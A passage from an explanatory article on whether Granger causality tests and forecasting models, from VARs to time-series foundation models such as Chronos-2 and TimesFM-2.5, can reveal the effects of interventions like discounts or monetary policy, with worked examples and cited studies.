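To test the idea, Leeper and Zha simulate an economy in which the central bank switches between two regimes. Money grows by about 3% a year in one and 13% in the other, and people have to infer the regime from the money growth they observe. The table shows the results for output after 48 months. Expectations-formation effects are measured in standard deviations of the direct effect.

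| Policy shocks | Modesty statistic | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a standard deviation every month | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| One-third of a standard deviation every month | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Eight standard deviations for four months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The shocks in the first and last rows have the same total. The brief, very large intervention convinces people that the regime has changed, but they change their minds soon after it ends. A VAR could still be misleading about the first few months.

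An intervention can have a high value of M and still have little effect on how people form expectations. When Leeper and Zha make the regimes more alike, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the first intervention still has a modesty statistic of 3.32, but its expectations-formation effect is only −0.06. People can hardly detect a change between such similar regimes, so they have little reason to react to it.

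Leeper and Zha then apply the statistic to choices the Federal Reserve faced in September 1990, when the rate was 8.2%. Holding the rate there for four years gives a statistic of −7.09 for output and −4.51 for prices, so the VAR's forecast for that scenario is not credible. Central banks commonly published forecasts that assumed an unchanged rate.

A shorter tightening, which raises the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months, is modest by this measure, with statistics of −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. The alternative was the actual path, in which the rate fell to 6.91% by January.

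| Probability, as forecast from September 1990 | Tighter policy | Actual path |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls in 1991 | 53% | 27% |
| Inflation is below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 | 57% | 36% |

These are large differences for a policy committee, so modest interventions can matter. Inflation actually fell to 3% by 1992 without the tightening, but we cannot tell from that outcome whether the estimated difference between the two policies was right. The statistic also averages over four years, whereas the tighter path begins with a policy shock of 2.3 standard deviations in October, which investors might well have noticed.

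### Scenarios built from chosen shocks

An analyst may want to fix the path of the interest rate and also choose what causes it. In *Structural Scenario Analysis and Stress Testing with Vector Autoregressions* (2017), Antolín-Díaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez note that forecasters usually specify a path without saying which shocks might have produced it. Their published version, *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs* (2021), provides tools for building scenarios from structural shocks. The analyst chooses the shocks that produce the path, and the other shocks keep their usual distribution.

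With the rate held one point above its baseline, the two-shock example gives these results:

| Shocks that adjust to produce the path | Expected change in inflation | Standard deviation of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and policy, in the most likely combination | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| Demand only | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy only | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Inflation is much less certain in the last row because the central bank holds the rate one point higher whatever happens to demand. Normally it would raise the rate further in a boom and cut it in a slump. Here policy shocks cancel that response, so π = d − 0.5, and each unit of demand adds a full point to inflation instead of half a point.

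The 2021 paper also proposes a measure of how plausible a scenario is. In the example, a demand shock of half a standard deviation raises the rate by one point, while a policy shock must be a full standard deviation to have the same effect. The policy scenario is therefore less typical of the past, though neither scenario is unusual.

These results depend on having identified the shocks. A popular approach is to assume only the signs of their effects, such as that a policy shock raises the rate and lowers inflation, while a demand shock raises both. Most economists would accept these assumptions. But according to slides on *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs*, from a 2018 event at the Bank of England, a few sign restrictions can leave a large set of models with very different implications. In the example, the restrictions rule out almost nothing. A one-point policy shock could lower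 inflation by 0.05 points or by 5, and either value would fit the variances and the covariance exactly.

The slides recommend adding restrictions from the historical record. Many economists agree, for example, that the Federal Reserve's sharp tightening in October 1979 was largely a decision to change course rather than its usual response to the economy. Researchers can then discard a model that attributes the tightening mainly to demand.

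### Changing the rule itself

A central bank may also want to know what would happen if it always responded more strongly to demand. In the two-shock example, the effects of policy shocks are enough to answer this. The bank raises the rate by one point for each unit of demand, and inflation rises by 0.5. If it raised the rate by two points instead, the extra point would have the same effect as a policy shock of 1, which lowers inflation by 0.5, so inflation would not change.

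The calculation is harder when people look ahead, because a new rule changes the rates they expect in future quarters. In *What Can Time-Series Evidence Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf show that estimated policy shocks can still be sufficient if the economy is approximately linear and the rule affects people's decisions only through the current and expected future path of the policy rate. The researcher then needs to know how the economy responds to news about the rate at each future date.

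Suppose that, after a rise in demand, the new rule requires the rate to be one point higher than under the old rule, both this quarter and next. Researchers have estimated the effects of two kinds of policy shock. The first raises the rate by 1 this quarter and by 0.5 next quarter, and lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.4. The second is an announcement that raises only next quarter's rate, by 1, and lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.2. The first shock plus half of the second produces the required path and lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

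A researcher who knew only about the first kind of shock could reach the same path by adding another surprise of 0.5 next quarter. But people would not know about that second shock in advance, so inflation now would fall by only 0.4. People would not be surprised like this every quarter under a rule that everyone understood. Combining shocks that people learn about at the start avoids that form of the Lucas critique.

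In principle the method needs a separate shock for every future date, but researchers have far fewer. McKay and Wolf combine two existing measures of monetary policy shocks to approximate the new rule as closely as possible. Their condition also fails in Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve, where a new rule changes how firms interpret the same price, even if they expect the same path for policy.

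### Scenarios at central banks

Leeper and Zha note that in 2000 the Bank of England projected growth and inflation more than two years ahead assuming that its interest rate would not change. Its main projection now uses the interest-rate path that financial markets expect, and the Bank also publishes scenarios that start from an economic cause. In one scenario in its May 2025 *Monetary Policy Report*, demand was weaker, partly because uncertainty made households and businesses cautious, and inflation was lower than in the baseline. In the other, wage and price pressures were more persistent and supply was weaker, so inflation was higher.

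The European Central Bank took a similar approach in June 2025 with scenarios for American trade policy. Its staff expected growth and inflation to be lower than in the baseline if trade tensions escalated, and growth to be higher and inflation slightly higher if the tensions were resolved.

Scenarios like these help a committee plan its response to events outside its control, but they don't estimate the effect of that response. If the Bank of England cut its rate because demand was weak, low rates would accompany low inflation, just as high rates accompany high inflation in the example when demand is the cause. To find out what the cut itself did to inflation, the Bank's economists would still need to estimate the effect of a policy shock.

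## Whether a Granger test can tell if an intervention will work

The four views disagree most about what follows from a positive Granger result. In the first view, it is reason enough to run scenarios with the driver. In the other three, the analyst still needs an argument about common causes, invariance or shocks. Small models with known equations are useful for examining this disagreement because the true effect of an intervention is known. In such models, the test can be positive for a driver that has no effect and negative for one that works perfectly.

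### A positive result without an effect

Return to the shop near the fair, where customers ignore discounts, and suppose that events there happen in a fixed order. Visitors book hotel rooms for the fair (Z). A week later the manager hears about the bookings and deepens the discount (x). A week after that, the visitors arrive and buy things (y). Measured from their usual levels,

x(t) = Z(t−1) + u(t)

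y(t) = Z(t−2) + v(t)

Let Z, u and v be independent of each other and from week to week, each with a variance of 1. Past sales then don't help forecast sales, and the forecast error has a variance of 2. Last week's discount helps because it reflects the bookings that bring this week's visitors. The best forecast adds 0.5 units of sales for each point of last week's discount, which cuts the error variance to 1.5. With 100 weeks of data, the F statistic will be around 32, well above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. An analyst who deepens the discount by two points in the model will forecast 1.0 extra units of sales, but sales won't change if head office orders that deeper discount.

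If the analyst also has the hotel bookings, the discount adds nothing to the forecast and the test gives the right answer. An imperfect record of the bookings is not enough. If the analyst has only a survey of hotels with an error variance of 0.25, the discount keeps a coefficient of 0.17 and cuts the forecast variance from 1.20 to 1.17. A test on 100 weeks will usually miss this improvement, but a test on 1,000 weeks will almost always detect it, so more data makes the wrong answer more likely.

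Chen and Hsiao (2010), in *Looking Behind Granger Causality*, work out which causal diagrams produce a positive result. They assume linear relations, normally distributed errors and faithfulness (effects never cancel exactly). In a test with only two series, the driver Granger-causes the target if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the driver's past to the target or a common cause affects both, in each case by a route that avoids the target's own past. A positive result does not distinguish between these two situations.

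Chen and Hsiao also note that economic series often Granger-cause each other in both directions, which makes the results hard to interpret. A persistent common cause alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that 80% of Z carries over from one week to the next and that Z affects x and y at the same time. Each series is then a separate noisy reading of Z. Adding the past values of either series to the forecast of the other cuts the forecast variance from 2.37 to 2.23, although neither series affects the other.

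A Granger test can even get the direction of causation backwards when people act on what they expect. Suppose that each year investors learn news that accounts for about half of the variance in next year's dividend, and that the interest rate is 5%. Good news immediately raises the share price by the extra dividend divided by 1.05. Each extra dollar on the price therefore goes with an extra $1.05 of dividend a year later, and knowing the price halves the variance of the error in forecasting the dividend. If the news is unrelated from year to year, past dividends don't help to forecast the price, so the test finds a link only from price to dividend. But the price rose because investors expected a larger dividend, so someone who bid up the shares for another reason would not make the company pay out more.

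This is consistent with Granger's principle that causes come before effects, because the news came before both the price and the dividend. But the analyst has no record of the news. The same error can occur with any driver that people set by looking ahead, such as interest rates, stock orders and advertising budgets.

### A negative result despite a full effect

Now let y be a country's output relative to its trend, and let x be the stimulus that its central bank provides, which affects output a quarter later:

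y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + 0.5·x(t−1) + e(t)

The error e has variance 1. If the central bank does nothing, slumps and booms persist, and output has variance 1 / (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. Suppose instead that the bank sets x(t) = −1.6·y(t), stimulating the economy in a slump and restraining it in a boom. The stimulus contributes 0.5 × (−1.6) = −0.8 times last quarter's output, which cancels the 0.8 that would have carried over. Output then equals e(t), and its variance falls to 1.

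The bank's policy has removed nearly two-thirds of the variance of output. But the stimulus is always −1.6 times output, so past stimulus adds no information to past output and cannot improve the forecast. A Granger test will be negative however much data it uses. The same happens under a weaker rule, such as x(t) = −0.8·y(t), because the stimulus is still an exact function of output.

An analyst can't even tell from the data whether stimulus raises or lowers output. In the equation y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1), every pair of coefficients with a = 1.6·c fits equally well. These pairs include the true values, a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, but also a = 0 and c = 0, which would mean policy has no effect, and a = −0.8 and c = −0.5, which would mean stimulus lowers output. Software that drops one of the two inputs to get around the problem will report that the other has no effect.

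Thomas Sargent and others had already shown that money can Granger-cause output even when the central bank has no control over output. In *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* (1981, published in *Economica* in 1984), the economist Willem Buiter presented models with rational expectations in which money does not Granger-cause output, yet the central bank's rule for responding to the economy changes how much output varies. He concluded that Granger tests measure "incremental predictive content" and give no information about what a different policy rule would do.

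Granger replied in an unpublished comment in 1986. He did not dispute the examples, but he called the framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". He argued that real policymakers have imperfect control of their instruments, different information from the public, imperfect models and unclear goals. He also objected to Buiter's assumption that a policy could affect the economy in the same period, because Granger's definition of causality requires a lag.

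### Whether imperfect control rescues the test

Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, answered that none of this mattered. He added random errors to the policy rule to represent imperfect control and changing goals, and the instrument still failed to Granger-cause the target. With the numbers from the example, his system is

x(t) = −1.6·y(t−1) + n(t)

y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + 0.5·x(t) + e(t)

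where n is the random part of policy. By the end of the quarter, n has had its effect on output. Next quarter's output depends on this quarter's output and on new errors, so the past stimulus adds nothing, however large n is.

Buiter's answer depends on the stimulus acting within the same quarter. He wrote that his results hold for any lag between a policy and its effect, but that is not so in the example above, where the effect takes a quarter. Add a random part to that rule, so that x(t) = −1.6·y(t) + n(t). Output becomes

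y(t) = 0.5·n(t−1) + e(t)

A forecaster can't predict n(t−1) from past output alone, but can calculate it from past output and past stimulus together, since it equals x(t−1) + 1.6·y(t−1). The stimulus now Granger-causes output, and a regression on the past of both series recovers the true coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5.

So Granger was right that imperfect control makes a difference when the effect is lagged. The test's usefulness depends on how imperfect the control is. The table shows how many quarters of data an analyst needs for an 80% chance of a positive result at the 5% level.

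| Variance of the random part of policy | Forecast variance using past output | Forecast variance using past output and stimulus | Quarters of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 1.0025 | 1 | About 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 1.025 | 1 | About 310 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | About 35 |

A careful central bank could therefore have complete control over output while a Granger test on any existing record found nothing. In the same-quarter version of the model, the Granger test is negative at any level of noise, but an ordinary regression of output on the same quarter's stimulus and last quarter's output gives the correct effect of 0.5. An analyst who required a positive Granger result before running a scenario would discard a model that gives the right effect.

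Granger's point about information also applies in the other direction. If the government sees signs of a boom that the public does not, its policy will reflect that private information and may help to forecast output even if it has no effect on output. Buiter notes this in his rejoinder, and the example of the manager and the hotel bookings works the same way.

Buiter also found both sides of the argument in Granger's 1980 paper. Granger writes in one paragraph that only the part of a government-controlled interest rate that nobody can forecast has any policy impact. This is wrong, because the stimulus in the example is completely predictable from output and still removes most of the variance. In the next paragraph, Granger writes that controllability is a much deeper property than causality, and Buiter presents his two papers as elaborating on that remark.

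### American money and Hong Kong output

Few policymakers pursue a single goal as strictly as the central bank in the example. In *Geometric and Long Run Aspects of Granger Causality*, Al-Sadoon (2013) notes that the link between causality and control that Granger described in 1988 covered only rather extreme cases, in which the policymaker cares about one variable. If the bank also responds to something unrelated to output, such as trouble in the banking system, that response makes the stimulus informative about output, just as the random part n does.

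Rodríguez and Rowe (2005), in *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, study a policy that responds to one economy and also affects another. They argue that if the Federal Reserve uses everything it knows to keep American output on trend, the remaining fluctuations are its forecast errors, which are unrelated to anything it knew when it acted, including its own policy. Hong Kong fixes its currency to the US dollar, so it largely imports American monetary policy, but the Federal Reserve does not try to stabilize Hong Kong's economy. American policy should therefore Granger-cause output in Hong Kong but not in the United States.

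They tested this on quarterly data from 1986 to 1999, measuring policy by either the American money supply or the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. In models with both countries' output, the p-values for Hong Kong ranged from below 0.01 to 0.09 when the tests included long-run relations between the series. For the United States they ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Shocks to American money accounted for about 26% of the uncertainty in a three-year forecast of Hong Kong's output, compared with 4% for American output.

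Rodríguez and Rowe predicted this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each equation has about 26 coefficients and fewer than 50 usable quarters, so a negative result for the United States would not be surprising even if the Federal Reserve had made large random errors. Rodríguez and Rowe also warn about the sample size. They found no clear link (p = 0.43) in one of their simpler models, which included only the federal funds rate and Hong Kong's output.

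The positive result for Hong Kong has another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve responds to news about the American economy, and American customers buy Hong Kong's exports, so news of a coming boom could affect policy first and Hong Kong's output later. Including past American output in the model controls only for the part of that news already reflected in that output. A common cause of this kind would also produce a link between American policy and Hong Kong's output, while stabilization would still hide the link between policy and output in the United States. Rodríguez and Rowe nevertheless say that no explanation but theirs is reasonable.

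### Errors that come from the data

Even when the driver varies for unrelated reasons and there is no common cause, the way people record the series can change the result. A weekly sales table can make a delayed effect look instantaneous, which Granger blamed on infrequent records. Suppose a discount varies independently from day to day with a variance of 1, and each point adds one unit to the next day's sales, which also have an error variance of 1. With daily records, knowing yesterday's discount halves the forecast variance, and about two weeks of data are enough to detect the link. In weekly totals, six of the seven daily discounts affect sales in the same week. Knowing last week's total discount cuts the forecast variance only from 14 to about 13.8, so the analyst needs around nine years of data. If someone records only Mondays, the link disappears, because Monday's sales depend on Sunday's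 discount.

The weekly totals still contain most of the effect, since a regression of sales on the same week's discount gives a coefficient of 0.86. But this correlation is within a single week, so the order of events no longer helps to establish which variable affects the other.

Testing last week's value of a driver is not a Granger test if the regression also includes this week's value. *(Granger) Causality*, a help page for the statistics package RATS, warns that several papers have wrongly called it one. If the driver and the target are connected only because their errors move together within the same week, the driver's lagged value will usually have a nonzero coefficient in such a regression, even though its past does not help to forecast the target.

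Infrequent records can also make a Granger test find a link where there is no effect. Suppose customers tend to come back after three days, so that sales follow y(t) = 0.5·y(t−3) + e(t), where e(t) has variance 1. The manager sets each day's staffing to match the previous day's sales, x(t) = y(t−1), and staffing has no effect on sales. With daily records, staffing adds nothing to a forecast that already uses past sales. If both series are recorded only every second day, the sales figure from three days ago is missing, but the staffing figure from two days ago is equal to it. Adding staffing to the forecast then reduces the forecast error variance from 1.25 to 1.

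Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2018), in *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling*, give a more general example in which recording every second value creates a false link, contrary to an earlier claim that it could not. They also prove that if the target is recorded exactly, independent measurement noise in the driver can neither create a link in a two-series test nor completely remove one. The noise does weaken a real link. If x has variance 1 and y(t) = 0.5·x(t−1) + e(t), noise with variance 1 in the record of x halves the estimated coefficient to 0.25.

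Noise in the target is more dangerous because it can make an input with no effect improve the forecast. Suppose that 80% of customer numbers carry over from day to day and that the manager, who can see the shop floor, matches staffing to the true number of customers. The analyst's customer figures come from a door counter that makes random errors. Past staffing is then an exact record of how busy the shop was, while past counts are only approximate. If the counter's errors and the daily changes both have a variance of 1, adding past staffing reduces the variance of the forecast error from 2.37 to 2. The best forecast ignores the counter and uses only staffing, even though staffing has no effect on customer numbers. Anderson and colleagues prove that a little noise creates only a small distortion. If the counter's errors have a variance of 0.01, staffing reduces the variance of the forecast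 error by less than 1%.

Delays in the target's record can reverse a link. Suppose staffing responds to sales after two weeks, but the accounts date each sale three weeks late. Staffing will then appear to predict sales one week ahead. Anderson and colleagues use a delay like this to explain why some filters, such as smoothing, can create false links. In general, an analyst should avoid any adjustment that mixes the driver's past into the target. For example, if the driver x and the target y are unrelated but someone adjusts the target to y(t) + 0.5·x(t−1), the test will detect a link that the adjustment created.

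| Problem with the data | Can it create a false link? | Can it hide a real one? |
|---|---|---|
| Records too infrequent | Yes, if the driver carries information about unrecorded values of the target | Yes |
| Totals over long periods | Yes | Yes, in samples of ordinary length |
| Noise in the driver only | No | It weakens the link, so a short record may miss it |
| Noise in the target | Yes, if the driver responds to the target | It makes the link harder to detect |
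| Noise in a recorded common cause | Yes | Only if the remaining bias cancels the effect |
| Target recorded late | Yes, if the driver responds to the target | Yes, if the delay exceeds the number of lags in the test |

Several of these false links arise because the driver responds to the target. Prices, staffing and interest rates normally respond this way, so the drivers that managers and policymakers control are among the most prone to false links.

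### When the test does detect a cause

The econometrician Halbert White and several colleagues worked out when a Granger test and a claim about interventions amount to the same thing. White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, prove the main results, and White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, apply them to policy. With one lag, they start from an equation that describes how the target really comes about:

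y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ε contains every other influence on the target, recorded or not. If somebody changes x(t−1) by one unit and leaves everything else alone, y(t) changes by c. The driver is a structural cause of the target if c is not zero.

The crucial assumption is conditional exogeneity. It requires the driver to be independent of ε among periods with the same past values of the target and the same covariates W, which are other recorded variables. In the shop, once the analyst knows last week's sales and W, the size of the discount must provide no further information about anything else that affects sales.

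Under this assumption, the expected value of y(t), given the past and W, is

a·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + E[ε(t) | y(t−1), W]

The last term does not contain the driver, so if the analyst models that term correctly, the regression coefficient on x(t−1) is c. Testing whether this coefficient is zero then tests whether the driver is a structural cause. The coefficients on the covariates W are useful only for prediction, so the analyst should not use them to run what-if scenarios.

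White and Lu also prove that when c is zero, the driver Granger-causes the target, given W, exactly when conditional exogeneity fails. A positive result therefore means that the driver affects the target, that something in ε moves with the driver even given W, or both. For the shop near the fair, ε(t) is Z(t−2) + v(t) and the discount also contains Z(t−2), so conditional exogeneity fails if W is empty. It holds if W is the hotel bookings, but still fails, though less badly, if W is the inaccurate survey of hotels.

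The equivalence also requires that past values of the target and W do not completely determine the driver. The central bank that always sets x(t) = −1.6·y(t) violates this condition, and White and Pettenuzzo cite Buiter's work on this exception. They also criticize a statement by Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon that policy is unlikely to be effective if the instrument does not Granger-cause the target. They point out that the statement assumes the errors are independent from period to period, which secures exogeneity. Exact control is a reason to doubt the statement even when that assumption holds. The test would be uninformative in White and Pettenuzzo's own first example of a policy rule, in which the policymaker adjusts the instrument in exact proportion to changes in the target.

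W can include values from later periods, provided the driver does not affect them. For example, it could include taxi takings from the week when the fair's visitors arrive, which indicate how many people came and do not depend on a grocer's discounts. Those takings are not available in time to forecast that week's sales. With covariates like this, the procedure no longer tests forecasting ability in Granger's original sense, and White and Pettenuzzo say that neither version of noncausality implies the other without further conditions.

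The analyst could instead use the taxi takings to check exogeneity. The analyst knows that discounts do not affect takings, so if past discounts help to forecast takings, given W, some common cause must be missing from W. In the example, a point of discount would predict 0.5 extra units of takings, the same as for sales. Passing this check supports exogeneity only if the common causes that affect sales would also affect taxi takings.

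Conditional exogeneity plays much the same role as an adjustment set in a causal diagram. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects the two approaches by relating each to direct causality. The first view is therefore right in the special case where conditional exogeneity holds, but that assumption comes from the second view. An analyst cannot establish it by rerunning the Granger test.

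White and Pettenuzzo add the condition that the target must not respond to the instrument within the same period. This is meant to keep the target's equation the same when the policymaker changes the rule. In the central-bank example, if stimulus acts a quarter later, the equation with coefficients 0.8 and 0.5 holds under any rule. If it acts at once, a forecaster who uses only past values gets a coefficient on past output of 0 under the stabilizing rule and 0.8 with no policy. White and Pettenuzzo present their condition as an alternative to super exogeneity that applies to some systems where weak exogeneity fails. It does not fully answer Lucas, because they assume that the public's response coefficients stay fixed, while firms in Lucas's model change theirs when the tax rule changes.

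### Uses of the test in a what-if analysis

The most dependable use of a Granger test is to check for feedback from sales to discounts, which would rule out strong exogeneity. The analyst should also ask the manager whether sales affect discounts, since the test can miss feedback. The central bank in the example responds to every movement in output within the quarter and stabilizes output completely. Neither output nor stimulus can then be predicted from their past values, so the test detects no feedback.

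The test can also help to choose lags. Suppose advertising affects sales only after two months. A model with a single monthly lag will give a scenario difference of zero, and a test on two lags would detect the missing lag if advertising varied for reasons unrelated to sales. But in a case like the hotel bookings, the selected lag is the time between the manager's reaction and the visitors' arrival, not the time customers take to respond to a discount.

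A negative result can be evidence against a claim that a driver has a large effect, if the driver has moved enough for reasons unrelated to the target. The confidence interval is more informative than the F statistic for this purpose. Suppose a consultant claims that stimulus has a coefficient of 0.5, and an analyst tests the claim on 100 quarters of data. If the random part of policy has a variance of 1, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.1, so an estimate near zero is strong evidence against the claim. If that variance is 0.01, the standard error is about 1, and the same estimate is compatible with both 0.5 and -0.5.

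No version of the test gives the sign or size of an intervention's effect when a common cause is missing. In the earlier example of the shop and the hotel bookings, last week's discount might also have a real effect, c, on this week's sales. This effect could be negative if customers stock up during a discount and buy less afterwards. Whatever the value of c, the bookings add 0.5 to the estimated coefficient.

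| True effect of last week's discount | Estimated coefficient | Forecast variance using past sales | Forecast variance using past sales and discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.625 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 1.5 |

If the true effect is −0.25, the discount is a cause and a long enough record will give a positive test, but the scenario difference has the wrong sign. If the effect is −0.5, the bias cancels it exactly and the test detects no effect. Including the discount improves the forecast by the same amount whether the effect is −0.25 or −0.75, so the F statistic cannot distinguish them. To correct the coefficient, the analyst needs to know how much of the variation in discounts came from the manager's response to the bookings.

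## How forecasting models answer what-if questions when the true effect is known

Unlike the small models in the last section, large pretrained forecasting models have equations too complex to solve by hand, so researchers have to test them to find out what their scenario differences measure.

A shop's records are a poor basis for testing what-if forecasts, because they show only one price and one sales figure each week. In a simulation, the researcher can run the same shop twice with identical random disturbances, changing only the discount. The difference in sales between the runs is the discount's exact effect, and the difference between a good model's forecasts for the two scenarios should match it. The researcher can also generate one history in which discounts depend on something that also affects sales, and another in which discounts are random. A test needs both, because association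 and effect are the same when discounts are random, so that history alone can't show which of the two a model estimates. Simulated data also avoid the risk that a model saw the test series during training. Laboratory rigs allow similar control over real physical processes.

### How the models take in a future path

Developers train a time series foundation model on many series so that it can forecast a new one without refitting. The user gives it the histories of the target and the driver, plus a future path for the driver. The model can infer how the driver and the target are related only from those histories.

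The models handle the driver differently. Amazon's Chronos-2 and NX-AI's TiRex-2 process all the series together in one network and accept inputs with or without known future values. Prior Labs' TabPFN-TS treats each time step as a row in a table and drops any input whose future values are missing. Google's TimesFM-2.5 processes only the target. An optional linear regression, XReg, relates the target to the driver's value at the same time step, and TimesFM-2.5 forecasts what the regression leaves unexplained.

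### Muted responses without a common cause

The simplest test leaves out common causes. In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) simulated six kinds of engineering system, including a vibrating spring and a process that responds after a delay. The driver was random noise, so nothing else could influence both it and the target. Won then changed the driver's next 128 values in six ways, such as doubling them or setting them to zero, and compared each scenario difference with the true effect. An error of 0 means an exact match, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting no change.

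TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors within 0.02 of 1 on every system. By default, both relate the target to the driver's value at the same moment, but a push on a spring changes its position over the moments that follow. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the driver as inputs, TimesFM-2.5's responses rose from less than 0.15 times the true size to between 0.81 and 1.08 times. Their timing was still poor, with errors of 0.40 to 0.87.

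Chronos-2 does use the driver's history. Its responses were in the right direction but were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. On the spring, its error was still 0.57 with 8,192 past observations. A regression of the target on its own past and the driver's past, much like the one-driver model in the first section, had an error of 0.02 with 256 observations. The regression had an advantage because it has exactly the right form for a spring, but the best classical method beat Chronos-2 on the other systems too.

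Chronos-2 unexpectedly improved when the target's record was noisier. On the spring, its error fell from 0.73 with a clean record to 0.37 when the noise was 30% as large as the target's own variation. The regression's error rose from 0.00 to 0.36, as expected of a method that uses its data well. Won considers Chronos-2's improvement consistent with a mismatch between these records and the series Amazon trained the model on.

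Another 26 minutes of training on 3,000 simulated series raised Chronos-2's responses to between 0.83 and 0.96 times the true size. The benefit was less consistent on real equipment, where Won could score only ordinary forecasts because nobody knew the true effects. The forecast error fell from 0.56 to 0.18 on one system but rose from 0.54 to 0.63 on another, where a simple regression's error was 0.08. Retraining also made Chronos-2 worse at forecasting series without a driver. On 200 hourly series from a forecasting competition, its median error rose by 29%.

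In these simulations, models that forecast more accurately also predicted the differences between scenarios more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.92. An unpredictable driver caused most of the target's movement, so a model could forecast well only if it got the driver's effect roughly right. The first section's warning about forecast accuracy still applies when a common cause moves both series, because a model can then forecast well without getting the effect even roughly right.

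### Associations in place of effects

Bai ran the test with a common cause, using a system with three equations:

z(t) = 0.6·z(t−1) + noise

x(t) = 0.5·x(t−1) + α·z(t−1) + noise

y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + β·x(t) + γ·z(t−1) + noise

In the shop example, z could be local interest in the fair, x the discount and y sales. One more point of discount raises the same week's sales by β, which is 1 in the main tests. The size of α determines how closely the manager's discounts follow interest in the fair, and γ is the effect of that interest on sales.

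α is positive in the observational histories and zero in the randomized ones, where discounts vary for reasons unrelated to the fair. The rest of the system stays the same. After each history, Bai makes the future discount one standard deviation deeper and divides the first week's change in forecast sales by the change in the discount. The "confounding gap" is the average result after observational histories minus the average after randomized ones. The gap is zero for a model that isolates the discount's effect, but also for one that ignores the discount, such as TimesFM-2.5 without XReg, so Bai also checks the size of the response after randomized histories.

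The benchmark is an ordinary regression fitted to the same history. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and the analyst has past values of z but not future ones. With enough data, the regression estimates both coefficients correctly, but forecasting sales also requires future values of z, which the method infers from the discount. In the observational history, each extra point of discount goes with 0.43 more units of z. Deepening the discount by one point therefore also raises the assumed value of z, and the scenario difference is 1.43 when the true effect is 1. When the regression is fitted to a randomized history, the discount doesn't help predict z, so the scenario difference is 1. The gap between the two histories is 0.43, and it disappears if the analyst supplies the future values of z and keeps them fixed in both forecasts.

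A perfect observational forecaster would have the same problem, because its predictions are conditional forecasts. Better training on the same kind of data would only bring a model closer to those forecasts, so it would not remove the confounding term described in the first section. According to Bai, removing that term requires either giving the model an adjustment set that it uses or training it on different data.

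Bai fixed the criteria for classifying the models before testing any of them. He tested Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on 600 histories for each of 25 combinations of α and γ, and the other two models on nine combinations. The second and third columns of the table show how much a model's gap grows when the regression's gap grows by 1.

| Method | Growth in gap, common cause hidden | Growth in gap, its past recorded | Share of gap left when its future is supplied | Effect given when the true effect is zero |
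|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.42 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.48 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | Drops the input | 89% | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 0.72 |

None of the four did better than the regression. The last column shows results for models given the past of the common cause. TabPFN-TS was also given the common cause's future values and still produced 0.44. After randomized histories, the models gave effects of almost exactly zero when the true effect was zero, so the false effects come from the common cause. Quadrupling the length of the history reduced Chronos-2's average gap on nine of the combinations only from 0.98 to 0.85.

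Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 have larger gaps than the regression because they include the long-run association in the first week's response. The regression contains last week's sales, which absorb part of the common cause's earlier influence. Without that term, the discount's coefficient picks up this influence too. When α and γ are both 1 and z is hidden, leaving out last week's sales raises the regression's gap from 0.63 to 0.99. The three models' gaps grow at 0.94 to 1.17 times the rate of the gap for the regression without last week's sales.

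These inflated responses are compatible with the muted ones that Won found. Given randomized histories, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 also slightly understated the effect here, at 0.81 to 0.97 times its true size. The inflation from the common cause more than offset this understatement.

An analyst who suspects a common cause would normally add it to the model. Adding its past values made almost no difference, with Chronos-2's average gap going from 0.77 to 0.73. Adding its future values removed less than half of Chronos-2's gap and about a tenth of the gap for TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5. In TiRex-2, the extra input caused a new error by weakening the model's response to the driver. Even after randomized histories, its estimate of the effect fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when the common cause influenced the target most strongly.

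The results were similar when Bai replaced the straight-line relations with curved ones, except that Chronos-2 adjusted better. Only 16% of its gap remained once it had the common cause's future values.

### Whether the information was there to use

Sometimes no method could give the right answer. Bai built pairs of systems that, like the two shops in the first section, produce the same records of driver and target but have different effects. In one pair, x equals z plus noise in both systems, and z and that noise each have a variance of 1. In the first system, y = x + z plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. In the second, y = 3z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, so x has no effect. In both systems, x has a variance of 2, y has a variance of 11.25, and their covariance is 3, so a regression of y on x gives a slope of 1.5.

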